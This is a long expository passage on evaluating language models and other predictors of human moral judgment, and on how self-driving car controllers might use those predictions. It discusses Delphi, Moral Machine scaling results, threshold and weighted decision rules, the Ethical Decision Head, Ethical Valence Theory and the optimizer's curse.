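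Delphi handled some changes of context well. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Other answers made no sense together. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi found it okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also quickly got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that, by the researchers' own account, Delphi had trouble judging unlawful acts. For example, an emergency might excuse running a red light, but being in a hurry never should. A self-driving car would need to make this distinction when deciding whether to cross a solid line.

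The most thorough criticism, made by Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, concerns the system's purpose more than its mistakes. They call any model of this kind "unsafe at any accuracy" and argue that ethics is a continuing public debate, which an average of the opinions held at one moment cannot replace. They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people think, because the answer "it's wrong" is an instruction to the user, whatever the designers intended. The data also mixed moral judgments with other kinds. For example, Delphi called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is health advice.

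The Allen Institute added a disclaimer to the website within days. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues say that they publish the judgments as those of particular participants and do not necessarily endorse them. They accept that a model trained on crowds will learn the crowd's prejudices, and propose combining it with explicit principles that can override it. They take this approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethical theory must adjust principles and considered judgments to fit each other.

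This is a better answer to the charge of prejudice than to the charge of giving advice. Delphi could have output "most of our American participants would call this wrong", which a survey can check. A car would need that kind of output too. But once the controller adds λf to the driving score, the prediction pushes the car towards some manoeuvres and away from others, however the output is worded.

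### The Moral Machine with language models

Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology has tested language models on the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas, rather than on the everyday situations Delphi's makers wanted to cover. His 2024 study set out the method. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, covers 75 configurations of language models, with 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It measures how closely the models' own choices resemble those of the website's visitors, not how well the models predict what people would say.

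Takemoto recorded each model's choices in 10,000 generated dilemmas and calculated its nine average effects. If mₖ is the model's effect for factor k and hₖ is the human one, the distance between them is

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + ... + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Larger models came closer to the human effects. Their distance from those effects, D, was approximately proportional to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size therefore cuts the distance by about 21 per cent, and halving it takes a model roughly a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models.

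A coin toss provides a baseline for these distances. Tossing a coin favors no one, so all nine effects are zero, and their distance from the human effects listed earlier is about 1.07. The simplest of Takemoto's fitted trends that account for model family gives a distance of about 1.4 at one billion parameters and 0.7 at a trillion, if size is in billions as in his list of models. The trend matches the coin's distance at roughly 16 billion parameters. Smaller models typically did worse than a coin, which can happen when a model has a strong preference that people lack.

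Models that write out their reasoning before they answer were closer to the human effects. Takemoto's estimates imply that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30 per cent at one billion parameters but only 9 per cent at 100 billion. Newer models were no closer than older ones after he controlled for size and reasoning. He treats that result with caution because 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

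### Why a small distance is not enough

The distance compares nine averages, so it can be small even when a model is wrong about almost every dilemma. Suppose four equally common dilemmas each involve a choice between a young group and an old group, and the dilemmas differ only in details that the nine effects don't record. The table gives invented figures for how often people and two models spare the young group.

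| Dilemma | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 55% | 100% |
| 2 | 85% | 65% | 100% |
| 3 | 65% | 85% | 100% |
| 4 | 55% | 95% | 0% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Both models have an age effect of 0.50, the same as people's, so this effect adds nothing to their distance from the human results. But Model A has its strongest preference where people are most divided, and it differs from the human figure by 30 percentage points on average. Model B gives the same answer to a dilemma every time. It agrees with the majority in three out of four dilemmas but still differs from the human figure by 27.5 points on average.

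Model B's certainty would be a problem even if its answers always matched the majority's. In the third dilemma, 35 per cent of people would spare the old group, but the model's answers don't reflect this minority. A designer who used the model to exclude any manoeuvre that more than a third of people reject would never exclude one that the majority favoured. The model's calibration is worst when people disagree most, which is when a designer most needs to know how large the minority is.

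*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this problem in medicine. People picked the less popular of two patients in 17.31 per cent of answers, while eight language models did so in 0.24 to 6.19 per cent. The models also rarely took the option of flipping a coin. After models were further trained on human decisions, over 60 per cent of the coin flips they chose were in cases where the person had chosen one of the patients.

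*Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate moral reasoning in AI, cites two new benchmarks that test whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion in a population. For a car, the simplest approach may be to ask the model what percentage of people would object to a manoeuvre, then check its estimates against a survey. Repeating a question and counting the responses measures only how much the model's answers vary.

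### Recall or generalisation

A model could also do well on the Moral Machine because its training text included the results, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018 and which have since appeared in newspapers, lectures and hundreds of later papers. Takemoto points out that nobody can check this because most developers do not disclose their training data. He considers simple memorisation unlikely, because his generator can produce so many combinations that the exact dilemmas probably never appeared anywhere, and because the trend holds for models from different organisations.

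This argument addresses memorised dilemmas but not memorised findings. The distance depends on nine effects, and a model that has learned that people strongly prefer to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old has most of the information needed to get a small distance, even if none of the 10,000 dilemmas was in its training data. Larger models generally retain more of their training data, so recall could also produce a trend with size. Agreement between models from different organisations doesn't rule out recall either, since they are all trained on much the same public text. Takemoto's results are compatible with real generalisation but don't distinguish it from recall.

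Rewording scenarios can test whether a model responds to their meaning. If it does, a small change in wording that reverses the meaning should shift its rating about as much as it shifts people's. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the 464 scenarios from the encouraging study and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning, in one case by changing a single letter. They had 374 Americans rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four language models. The table shows some of the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini.

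| Original and changed wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Helped a man in a wheelchair cross → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

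The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones. Between the two versions, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, and the most responsive model's by 1.25.

Across the 30 original scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's average ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's but differed from them by about 0.9 points, because the model nearly always gave more extreme ratings. Across the reworded scenarios, the difference was about 2.8 points. Rating every reworded scenario as exactly neutral would have given a difference of only 1.1 points.

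One of the four models was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to imitate people using about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. It did no better than the original Llama 3.1 on the reworded scenarios. More survey data may therefore not be enough to fix the problem, at least when the data come from other kinds of questions.

This experiment supports only tentative conclusions. Some of the new versions are bizarre, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people may have given them middling ratings because they were baffled. Ratings of the man in the wheelchair also varied widely, perhaps because some people read "into" as "across". Most importantly, the four models were old or small even by 2025 standards. A current model might follow such changes far better, but someone would have to test one to find out.

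Another way to avoid recall is to write new dilemmas. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 fill in templates that controlled, for example, whether a harm was a means to the good outcome or a side effect. In one scenario, an architect renovates a park and residents lose it for a while. The researchers compared the ratings of 100 people with those of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on ten of these scenarios. Like the people, both models found an action less permissible when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. This is better evidence of generalisation than a match on published dilemmas, although GPT-4 had written the text that it then rated. Agreement about which of two versions is worse is also weak evidence that a model can predict how much worse people find it.

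Researchers could combine the two methods for driving. They would write pairs of traffic scenes that differ in one detail, such as whether a line is solid or dashed, whether a siren is on or off, or whether a cyclist is moving into or out of the lane. They would collect people's ratings after the model's training ended and not publish them until they had tested the model. For each pair, they would compare the change in the model's rating with the change in people's ratings. A model that gives the same rating with the siren on and off has the same ambulance problem as the utility model, even though its prompt includes the word "siren".

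Schröder and colleagues cite an objection that would apply even if a model passed its test. If researchers must validate the model against human answers for every new use, they could simply use the human answers. The objection is strong in psychology, where a study may have only a few dozen questions. But a car meets far more scenes than anyone could survey, so a model that passed a test on several hundred well-chosen scenes might still be useful for the rest.

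### Before a car could use one

Response time is the most obvious obstacle. A planner like the one Ren and colleagues describe, which evaluates 32 candidate trajectories ten times a second, would need 320 ratings a second. If a language model took two seconds to answer, a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel 28 metres while waiting. Because reasoning models took longer to answer, Takemoto gave them only half of his dilemmas, yet reasoning did the most to improve the small models that might fit on a car's computer.

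A company could avoid the delay by running a large model in advance on recorded and simulated scenes, then training a small, fast network to copy its ratings. But the language model is attractive because it can handle a wide range of scenes, and the small network would lose that breadth outside the kinds of scenes it was trained on.

Another difficulty is that a language model rates a description, which the car's software has to write. If the software leaves out the ambulance, the model cannot take it into account, and if it reports a dashed line where the line is solid, the model will rate a different manoeuvre from the one planned. Even an accurate description can affect the rating through what it includes. Mentioning a nearby school, for example, may lower the rating of a pass even though no child is in sight. Talat and colleagues argue that a short text is a poor substitute for a situation,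 and cite research in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. A model that also accepts images could rely less on text, but it could still misread the scene.

Researchers can separate errors in the description from errors in the prediction by collecting three ratings of each manoeuvre. One group of people rates a video, another rates the software's description of it, and the model rates the same description. Suppose the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.30 from the viewers, 0.60 from the readers and 0.65 from the model. The model is then within 0.05 of the readers, and most of its 0.35 error relative to the viewers comes from the description. Researchers would not detect the description error if they tested the model only on written scenes.

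Updating the language model is another problem, because a new model can agree with people about as well on average as the old one and still differ from it on particular scenes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini both reacted too little to Schröder and colleagues' rewordings, but they reacted to different ones. The permissibility ratings of the two models in Fränken and colleagues' study had a correlation of only 0.63 with each other, and their intention ratings had a correlation of 0.30.

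In the cyclist example, when a legal check rules out crossing the line, waiting scores 0.95 and the close pass 0.90. With λ at 0.5, the car would choose the close pass if a new version of the language model rated it just over 0.1 higher and rated waiting the same, even though nobody had changed the controller or decided that cyclists mattered less. Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to record the exact model version, prompt and settings. A manufacturer would also have to keep all three fixed, then rerun a standard set of scenes before each update and review every scene in which the chosen manoeuvre changed.

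Keeping the same version indefinitely can also leave its predictions out of date. Talat and colleagues note that such a model can at best mimic the people who supplied its data, as they were at the time. Public feeling about self-driving cars may shift quickly after a bad crash or a few uneventful years, so the manufacturer would need to survey new people periodically to check whether the old ratings still hold.

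## How a controller uses the prediction

A utility model and a language model both predict one response for each candidate action. The controller then needs a rule for choosing a manoeuvre from those predictions. The choice of rule can matter as much as the predictor's accuracy, because three reasonable rules can pick three different manoeuvres from the same predictions.

### Three rules on a narrow street

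Let c(s, a) be the driving penalty for an action, which rises with delay, hard braking and collision risk. It replaces the driving score J and has the opposite sign, so lower is better. Let the predicted response f(s, a) run from −1 (strong disapproval) to +1 (strong approval).

Under a highest-response rule, the controller ignores cost and picks the action with the largest

f(s, a)

Under a weighted rule, it picks the action with the largest

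λ f(s, a) − c(s, a)

This is the formula from the cyclist example, with −c in place of J. Under a threshold rule, the controller rejects every action with f(s, a) below a limit τ, then picks the remaining action with the smallest c(s, a).

Suppose parked cars have narrowed a street to a single lane, and a cyclist is coming the other way. The figures are made up.

| Candidate action | Cost c | Response f | f − c |
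|---|---|---|---|
| A: Stop before the gap and wait | 5 | +0.8 | −4.2 |
| B: Go first and make the cyclist brake | 2 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| C: Slow down and let the cyclist through first | 4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |

The highest-response rule picks A. The weighted rule with λ = 1 picks B, because B's low cost outweighs people's dislike of it. The threshold rule with τ = −0.5 rejects B and picks C, which has a lower cost than A.

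The weighted rule can produce any of these results in this scene. It picks B when λ is below about 1.8, C when λ is between 1.8 and 3.3, and A above that. But a designer has to choose one λ for thousands of different scenes, and its effect depends on the units. If the designer replaces the scale from −1 to +1 with one from 1 to 10, every difference in response becomes 4.5 times as large, and λ = 1 gives A instead of B. The highest-response rule would pick A on either scale.

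A weighted rule can also fail to pick a sensible compromise at any weight. Suppose C's predicted response were +0.2 instead of +0.5. People would still mildly approve of C, and the threshold rule would still pick it. But the weighted rule would pick B for λ below about 2.1 and A for λ above that, so it would never pick C.

The threshold rule has other weaknesses. It treats a response of −0.49 as no worse than +0.8, so the car will habitually choose the most efficient manoeuvre that people just about tolerate. If the designer sets τ at 0.9, no action on the narrow street passes, so the designer needs a fallback, such as braking gently to a stop.

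Collision risk causes a different problem under each rule. With the weighted rule, the risk can count twice, once in c and again in f, because people disapprove of dangerous manoeuvres. With the highest-response rule, it counts only as far as people notice it, and someone rating a video may miss ice on the road. With the threshold rule, a wrong prediction can remove the safest manoeuvre from the list. Under any of these rules, the car needs a separate safety check that the predictor cannot override.

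If that check is in place, the threshold rule seems the best starting point for ordinary driving. A designer can explain "never do what people strongly condemn" more easily than a particular value of λ, and small differences in predicted approval cannot make the car take a long detour. The rule also relies less on choosing the action with the highest predicted approval, which tends to favour actions the model has overrated.

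### Earlier filters

Roboticists were filtering out harmful actions before anyone proposed using predicted public approval to do it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a "consequence engine" that Winfield and colleagues had built for small wheeled robots. Before the robot moves, the engine simulates each possible action and scores the outcome for everyone involved, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. The paper's version keeps only the actions least harmful to humans, then the least harmful of those to the robot, and finally picks the one that ends closest to the robot's goal.

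In the original experiments, other robots played the humans and headed for a hole. The rescuing robot diverted a single "human" every time. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. These physical robots used a weighted sum of danger and distance, so both kinds of rule were already in use.

Dennis and colleagues' filter gives the robot a choice only when several actions tie for the best score. Many actions do tie, because they keep the human perfectly safe and so score 0. Predicted responses almost never tie (two similar actions might score 0.80 and 0.79), so the same filter would usually keep only the action with the highest predicted response. A threshold avoids this by keeping every action whose predicted response is high enough.

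The engine's designers wrote its scores by hand. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead used a learned filter in Jiminy Cricket, a collection of text adventure games. A language model trained on moral judgments scored the player's possible actions, and the software lowered the value of those the model scored as immoral.

### On board or only in training

A controller can apply any of the three rules while the car is driving by computing f for every candidate action each time it makes a plan. Developers can instead use the predictor only in training, as a reward model. A driving network then tries actions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely.

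Suppose an untrained network picks each of the three manoeuvres on the narrow street a third of the time, and its reward is f − c. The average reward is −3.43. The algorithm makes B more likely because its reward of −2.6 is 0.83 above that average, and makes A less likely because its reward is 0.77 below it. After many rounds, the network picks B almost every time. This is the same choice the weighted rule would make, but the network contains no separate values for f and c.

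If training worked perfectly, both methods would lead to the same manoeuvre. Training would avoid the delay of running a language model on the road. But it adds a second source of error, because the driving network can fail to learn what the predictor rewards, and the predictor itself can be wrong about how people would respond.

The two methods also differ in what engineers can inspect and change. With a predictor on board, the car can record f and c for every action it rejected. After a close pass, investigators could see whether the predictor had overestimated people's approval or the designers had set λ too low. With a network trained on the combined reward, the car can record only how likely the network was to pick each action. Engineers must retrain that network to change λ, and a penalty during training makes an action less likely but doesn't rule it out. An onboard threshold rules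 out every action whose prediction falls below it, even in an unfamiliar scene, though the prediction may be wrong there.

### The Ethical Decision Head

For unavoidable crashes, Mbrice and colleagues propose a component called the Ethical Decision Head, which uses human preferences only in training. They kept 40 of their 200 scenarios for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each possible path. The list matches information available in CARLA, a driving simulator, but the controller did not drive there. It chose one of its three actions once per scenario.

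A codebook lists the correct answer for each scenario under the utilitarian rule, which is to hit the fewest pedestrians. Swerving left is correct in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

The two raters came from a college population, and neither had formally studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics. They compared pairs of actions and said which was more ethically appropriate. Mbrice and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes the 40 numbers and an action and outputs a score. The model converts score differences into choice probabilities with the same formula as a utility model, but it doesn't compute scores as a weighted sum of features.

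The controller's total reward was

0.3 × base reward + 0.7 × learned reward

where the base reward encodes fixed safety constraints. The weights suggest that human preferences counted for more than twice as much as safety, but this also depends on how widely each reward varies. Mbrice and colleagues limited the learned reward to between −3 and +3, so it could separate two actions by at most 4.2 points after weighting. A difference of 14 in the base reward would cancel that out.

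After two million training decisions, an average of 12,500 for each of the 160 training scenarios, the controller agreed with the codebook in only 42.5 per cent of test scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human feedback and trained it directly on a reward from the simulated environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. They conclude that the model faithfully learned the raters' preference for self-sacrifice.

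The experiment does not show that the controller learned the raters' preferences, because Mbrice and colleagues measured accuracy against the codebook. A controller could score badly against the codebook whether it had learned the raters' views perfectly or learned almost nothing about them. Mbrice and colleagues would need to test the controller on comparisons that the raters had made and the model had not seen.

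The score of 42.5 per cent also comes from only 40 scenarios, of which the controller got 17 right, so its accuracy on similar scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 58 per cent. Picking one of the three actions at random would be right a third of the time, and always swerving left would be right about half the time if the test scenarios have the same mix as the full set. Both rates fall within that range, so the score alone cannot rule out that the controller ignored the scene.

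Across all 200 scenarios, the controller never chose to swerve left, one of its three possible actions, although this was the correct choice under the utilitarian rule in half of them. Mbrice and colleagues say that the controller departed from the rule in favour of self-sacrifice in about 50 per cent of scenarios. But any controller that never swerves left must break the rule in at least half of these scenarios, whatever the raters preferred.

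A preference for self-sacrifice could explain why the controller swerves right and never left, if swerving right usually endangered the car's own passengers and swerving left did not. Mbrice and colleagues would have to show that the scenarios were like this. They also suggest omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than harmful inaction. That could explain why a controller stays on course too often, but not why it swerves in only one direction.

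The paper also contains evidence for a competing explanation, that the reward model overfit. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. Mbrice and colleagues plot the learned reward against the controller's performance on the utilitarian goal. The learned reward levels off while performance keeps falling. In the caption, they attribute this to the reward model overfitting to noise in the preferences, which would mean it did not faithfully learn a preference. They had already made the model update less often to reduce overfitting.

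Mbrice and colleagues rule out a training failure partly because the same method succeeded with a second rule, which they call Kantian. Under that rule, staying on course is correct in all 200 scenarios, so a network can get a perfect score without using any information about the scene. That success shows that training can teach a network to always take one action, but not that it would keep a network using three different actions when the correct one varies by scene, which is where the utilitarian controller failed.

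The run without human feedback is better evidence because it shows that the network could learn much of the utilitarian rule from these scene descriptions. But that run left out both the raters' opinions and the reward model, so either could have caused the failure. The 90.3 per cent is also the highest value reached during training. It cannot be a simple share of 40 test scenarios, since 36 correct answers would give 90.0 per cent and 37 would give 92.5, so it may not be directly comparable with the 42.5 per cent.

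To distinguish between the two explanations, Mbrice and colleagues could replace the raters with a program that always prefers the action with fewer casualties, and train on the same number of comparisons. If the controller then got close to 90 per cent, the raters' preferences would be the likely cause of the original result. If it still never swerved left, the training method would be at fault.

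Mbrice and colleagues ask whether human feedback is the right tool when the goal is to follow a particular moral theory. In this case it isn't, because the designer can compute the utilitarian answer from the number of pedestrians in each path. Feedback makes sense if the designer wants the controller to reflect people's judgments, and then the designer should measure the controller's accuracy against those judgments.

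### Ranking people in advance

A controller can weigh moral considerations without predicting how people will respond to each action. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) uses Ethical Valence Theory. In this theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed by the car, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each road user also has a valence, which is a rank the designers assign in advance to their category, such as young pedestrian or adult passenger. When the car cannot avoid a crash, a rule called a moral profile combines the claims and valences.

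The harm to a road user is

harm = vulnerability × change in velocity

where the change in velocity is the one the crash causes. Evans and colleagues treat the risk as severe above a limit taken from accident research. The limit is 6.94 metres per second for hitting a pedestrian and 7.78 for a frontal collision between vehicles.

In a worked example, a car with three people inside must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless the risk to its own passengers is severe. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe. The table shows what the car hits.

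| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Pedestrian | Wall |
| 27 km/h | Wall | Pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every collision exceeds its limit, so each profile switches to protecting the other side, and the "altruistic" car hits the young pedestrian. This follows from the definitions, but few people choosing between the two profiles by name would expect it. A small change in speed near a limit could also reverse what the car does.

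The calculation allows for steering errors. Evans and colleagues assume that hitting the pedestrian does the passengers no harm, but give the car a 10 per cent chance of hitting the oncoming car instead and a 10 per cent chance of hitting the wall. Those collisions would do the passengers 8.77 and 15.80 units of harm, so the expected harm is

0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46

Public opinion can still influence the valences. Evans and colleagues base their example ranking partly on the Moral Machine results, which is why young pedestrians come first. But this opinion is about kinds of people, and it is used only once, before the car is on the road. The controller can then handle a new crash without predicting what anyone would think of it, as long as it can estimate the harm. Evans and colleagues admit that this estimate will be rough, because the car cannot know, for example, how the occupants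 of another vehicle are sitting.

The 2020 version applies only when every available action would harm someone or break traffic law. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) also uses the valences in ordinary driving. The car's reward includes a penalty for moving closer to another road user's predicted path, multiplied by a weight that reflects that road user's valence. If the weight for a cyclist is 1.5, a penalty of −2 becomes −3, which makes the car more likely to slow down or leave extra room.

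A penalty based on how close the car gets to other road users can distribute small risks among them, the second of the three uses for a response predictor, without a survey for each manoeuvre. It handles manners poorly, because a car that blocks a bus lane can annoy fifty people without getting close to any of them.

For unavoidable crashes, the 2023 version also offers a rule inspired by John Rawls. The car must obey traffic law and must not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation. Within those constraints, it minimises the largest expected harm to any one person, provided that nobody else's expected harm exceeds a danger limit. Each part of this rule can be argued for without survey data, which makes it easier to defend than a rating, although people may dislike some of its results.

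### A layer that tracks human reasons

A group at Delft University of Technology starts from people's reasons for wanting the car to behave in a certain way. Their work draws on meaningful human control, the theory that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people it affects. IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) reports that Lucas Suryana received his doctorate in June for developing this idea as a layer on top of a car's control system.

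Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, write the car's task as minimising driving cost, provided that

Rᵢ(s, a) ≥ τᵢ for every stakeholder i

This threshold rule uses several scores instead of one average response. The example has three stakeholders: a policymaker who wants the car to obey the road markings, a driver who wants to arrive quickly, and a cyclist who wants to be safe and comfortable. Each score R runs from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote the formulas themselves, drawing on studies of how drivers and cyclists behave.

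The policymaker's score is 1 while the car keeps to its own side of the road. When the car is d metres over the centre line, the score is

exp(−0.2d)

The driver's score falls in the same way with every second the car stays behind the cyclist after the driver's patience has run out. If both thresholds are 0.7, the driver's score fails after 1.8 seconds of impatience, and the policymaker's fails once the car is 1.8 metres over the line. The formula therefore lets the car cross a solid line a little, although the law may forbid crossing it at all.

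In operation, the layer monitors the scores and asks the planner for a new path when one falls below its threshold. This can detect a conflict but may not resolve it, because waiting frustrates the driver and overtaking breaks the policymaker's rule. In Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, the car then compares new trajectories by a weighted sum:

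S = B × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃)

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three stakeholders' scores for a trajectory and the weights w add up to 1. The balance factor B is 1 when the weights are equal and falls to 0 if the designers ignore a stakeholder completely.

Suryana and colleagues simulated a car behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h on an otherwise empty two-lane road. The car could overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

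This result is worrying for a method meant to respect the cyclist's reasons, and the formulas suggest how it could arise. They average each score over the whole trajectory, so a brief danger barely lowers it. If the car spends one second out of ten a metre closer than the cyclist finds safe, the cyclist's average falls only from 1 to 0.98. Being one metre too close also lowers the cyclist's score only as much as being one metre over the line lowers the policymaker's.

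The equal weights contribute to the problem too. Safety consistently came first in Suryana and colleagues' expert interviews, but here it has no more weight than the driver's time. The balance factor cannot correct this. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

Suryana and colleagues say that their method exposes such tensions and does not endorse breaking traffic law. They also found that small changes in the weights could abruptly change the winning trajectory. No cyclists or drivers rated the four trajectories, so the scores show what the formulas imply about people's reasons, but not whether people agree. A cheap survey could test that. If cyclists rated the small-gap pass lowest, the researchers would have to change the formula for the cyclist's score.

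More recently, the group has tested whether a language model that accepts images responds to reasons stated in its prompt. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) show a model the cyclist scene with and without a list of human reasons, such as safety and efficiency. They also vary how soon an oncoming vehicle would arrive, whether another vehicle is waiting behind, and how long the car has been following the cyclist. If the model's decision changes when only the list has changed, the reasons must have affected the decision as well as the model's explanation of it.

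Adding the reasons moved the model's decisions towards those that experts recommended, but the model responded to some changes in the scene more than to others. Before the main test, Suryana and colleagues picked the model and prompting method that agreed best with the experts when given the reasons, so some of the agreement comes from that selection. A prompt is also a vague way to set priorities. A designer can read a weight of one third in a formula, but has to test a model on many scenes to find out how much efficiency affects its decisions.

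### Updating the weights from public input

All of these designs rely on weights or rankings that could become outdated. Gros and colleagues propose a Socio-Technological Feedback Loop to keep theirs current. Researchers would estimate the weights from people's choices, engineers would build them into the car's decision system, and the public and other stakeholders would give their views on the results. The cycle would then repeat with new weights. The survey of Dutch students is a first attempt at estimating the weights.

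The survey includes a small example of feedback changing a model. Participants in an earlier study had suggested that a car should consider environmental harm. Gros and colleagues added it to their list of attributes, found that it influenced people's choices, and asked the new participants what else was missing. A company that only re-estimated the weights of its existing attributes would never discover the missing ones.

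New survey answers might leave part of the decision system unchanged. Gros and colleagues' two-stage model first filters options by harm and then chooses among the rest by predicted preference, which reverses the order of the threshold rule. The filter always selects mild harm over severe harm. It has no weight to update, and repeating the same survey could not provide evidence against it.

Reactions from the road would also be incomplete, because people can react only to what the cars do. If every car on the narrow street slows down and lets the cyclist through, the company learns nothing new about how people would react to a car that went first. It would still need to survey people about manoeuvres its cars don't make. It would also hear more from passengers, who have its app, than from cyclists, who may not know which company's car passed them.

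Updates could also make a fleet's behaviour unstable. Suppose people get used to assertive cars, and the average response to going first rises from −0.6 to −0.4. With the threshold at −0.5, the next update allows going first, and every car in the fleet starts doing it because the controller ranks it above the other permitted manoeuvres. Cyclists who rarely had to brake for these cars now have to brake every day. If they object strongly enough to push the average back below −0.5, the next update bans the manoeuvre and the fleet switches back.

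Two thresholds would reduce this problem. The company could allow a banned manoeuvre only when the average response to it rises above −0.3, and ban an allowed one only when the average falls below −0.5. It could also try each update in a few cars first and survey people who encountered those cars on the road.

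## How choosing the best-rated action magnifies prediction errors

Suppose a response predictor rates some of the manoeuvres a car considers too high and others too low, but its errors average out to zero. Its rating of the manoeuvre the car carries out will still be too high on average, because the controller picks the candidate with the highest rating, and a candidate is more likely to come first when its error is positive.

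Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. In the simplest case, all n candidates are equally good and their errors are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The winner's average error is then the average value of the largest of the n draws.

| Equally good candidates | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 32 | 2.07s |
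| 100 | 2.51s |

If people would rate each of ten manoeuvres 0.5 and s is 0.1, the winner's predicted rating will average about 0.65.

When the candidate actions are equally good, overrating the chosen one does no harm on the road, since any other choice would have been as good. An error does harm when it gives a worse action the highest rating. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With gaps of one standard deviation, the chance of picking the best option is 73 per cent and the average overrating is 0.54 standard deviations. With gaps of two standard deviations, the figures are 92 per cent and 0.21 standard deviations.

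Raising λ, the weight on the predicted response, gives more weight to people's views but also to the predictor's errors. Suppose people would rate three manoeuvres the same, the driving scores are 0.1 apart, and s, the standard deviation of the predictor's errors, is 0.2. At λ = 0.5, the errors add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each total, which equals the gap between scores, and the car picks the best manoeuvre 73 per cent of the time. At λ = 2.5, the noise rises to 0.5 and the car picks the best manoeuvre only 42 per cent of the time.

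### Shared and unequal errors

Candidate actions in one scene have much in common, so their errors do too. If a predictor overrates everything a car does near a school, it adds the same amount to every candidate and leaves their order unchanged. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) proves that when every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the selection bias is the bias for independent errors multiplied by

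√(1 − ρ)

If prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best-rated of ten equally good manoeuvres is overrated by 1.54s on average. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the average overrating halves to 0.77s. Shared errors still matter when the car accepts any manoeuvre that scores above a threshold, because an error that raises every score can let through a manoeuvre that people would condemn.

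Real candidates probably come in clusters. A planner might propose 16 slightly different ways of waiting behind a cyclist and 16 of passing. If the errors are identical within each cluster and independent between them, the car in effect chooses between two options, and the overrating is 0.56s instead of 2.07s. The number of candidates alone is therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem.

Errors can also differ in size, in which case choosing the best-rated manoeuvre favours unfamiliar ones, whose predictions are less accurate. Suppose ten manoeuvres are equally good, nine of them familiar with errors of about 0.1 and one unfamiliar with an error of about 0.5. The unfamiliar one gets the highest rating roughly 38 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if all the errors were the same size. When it does, its rating is too high by about 0.5 on average.

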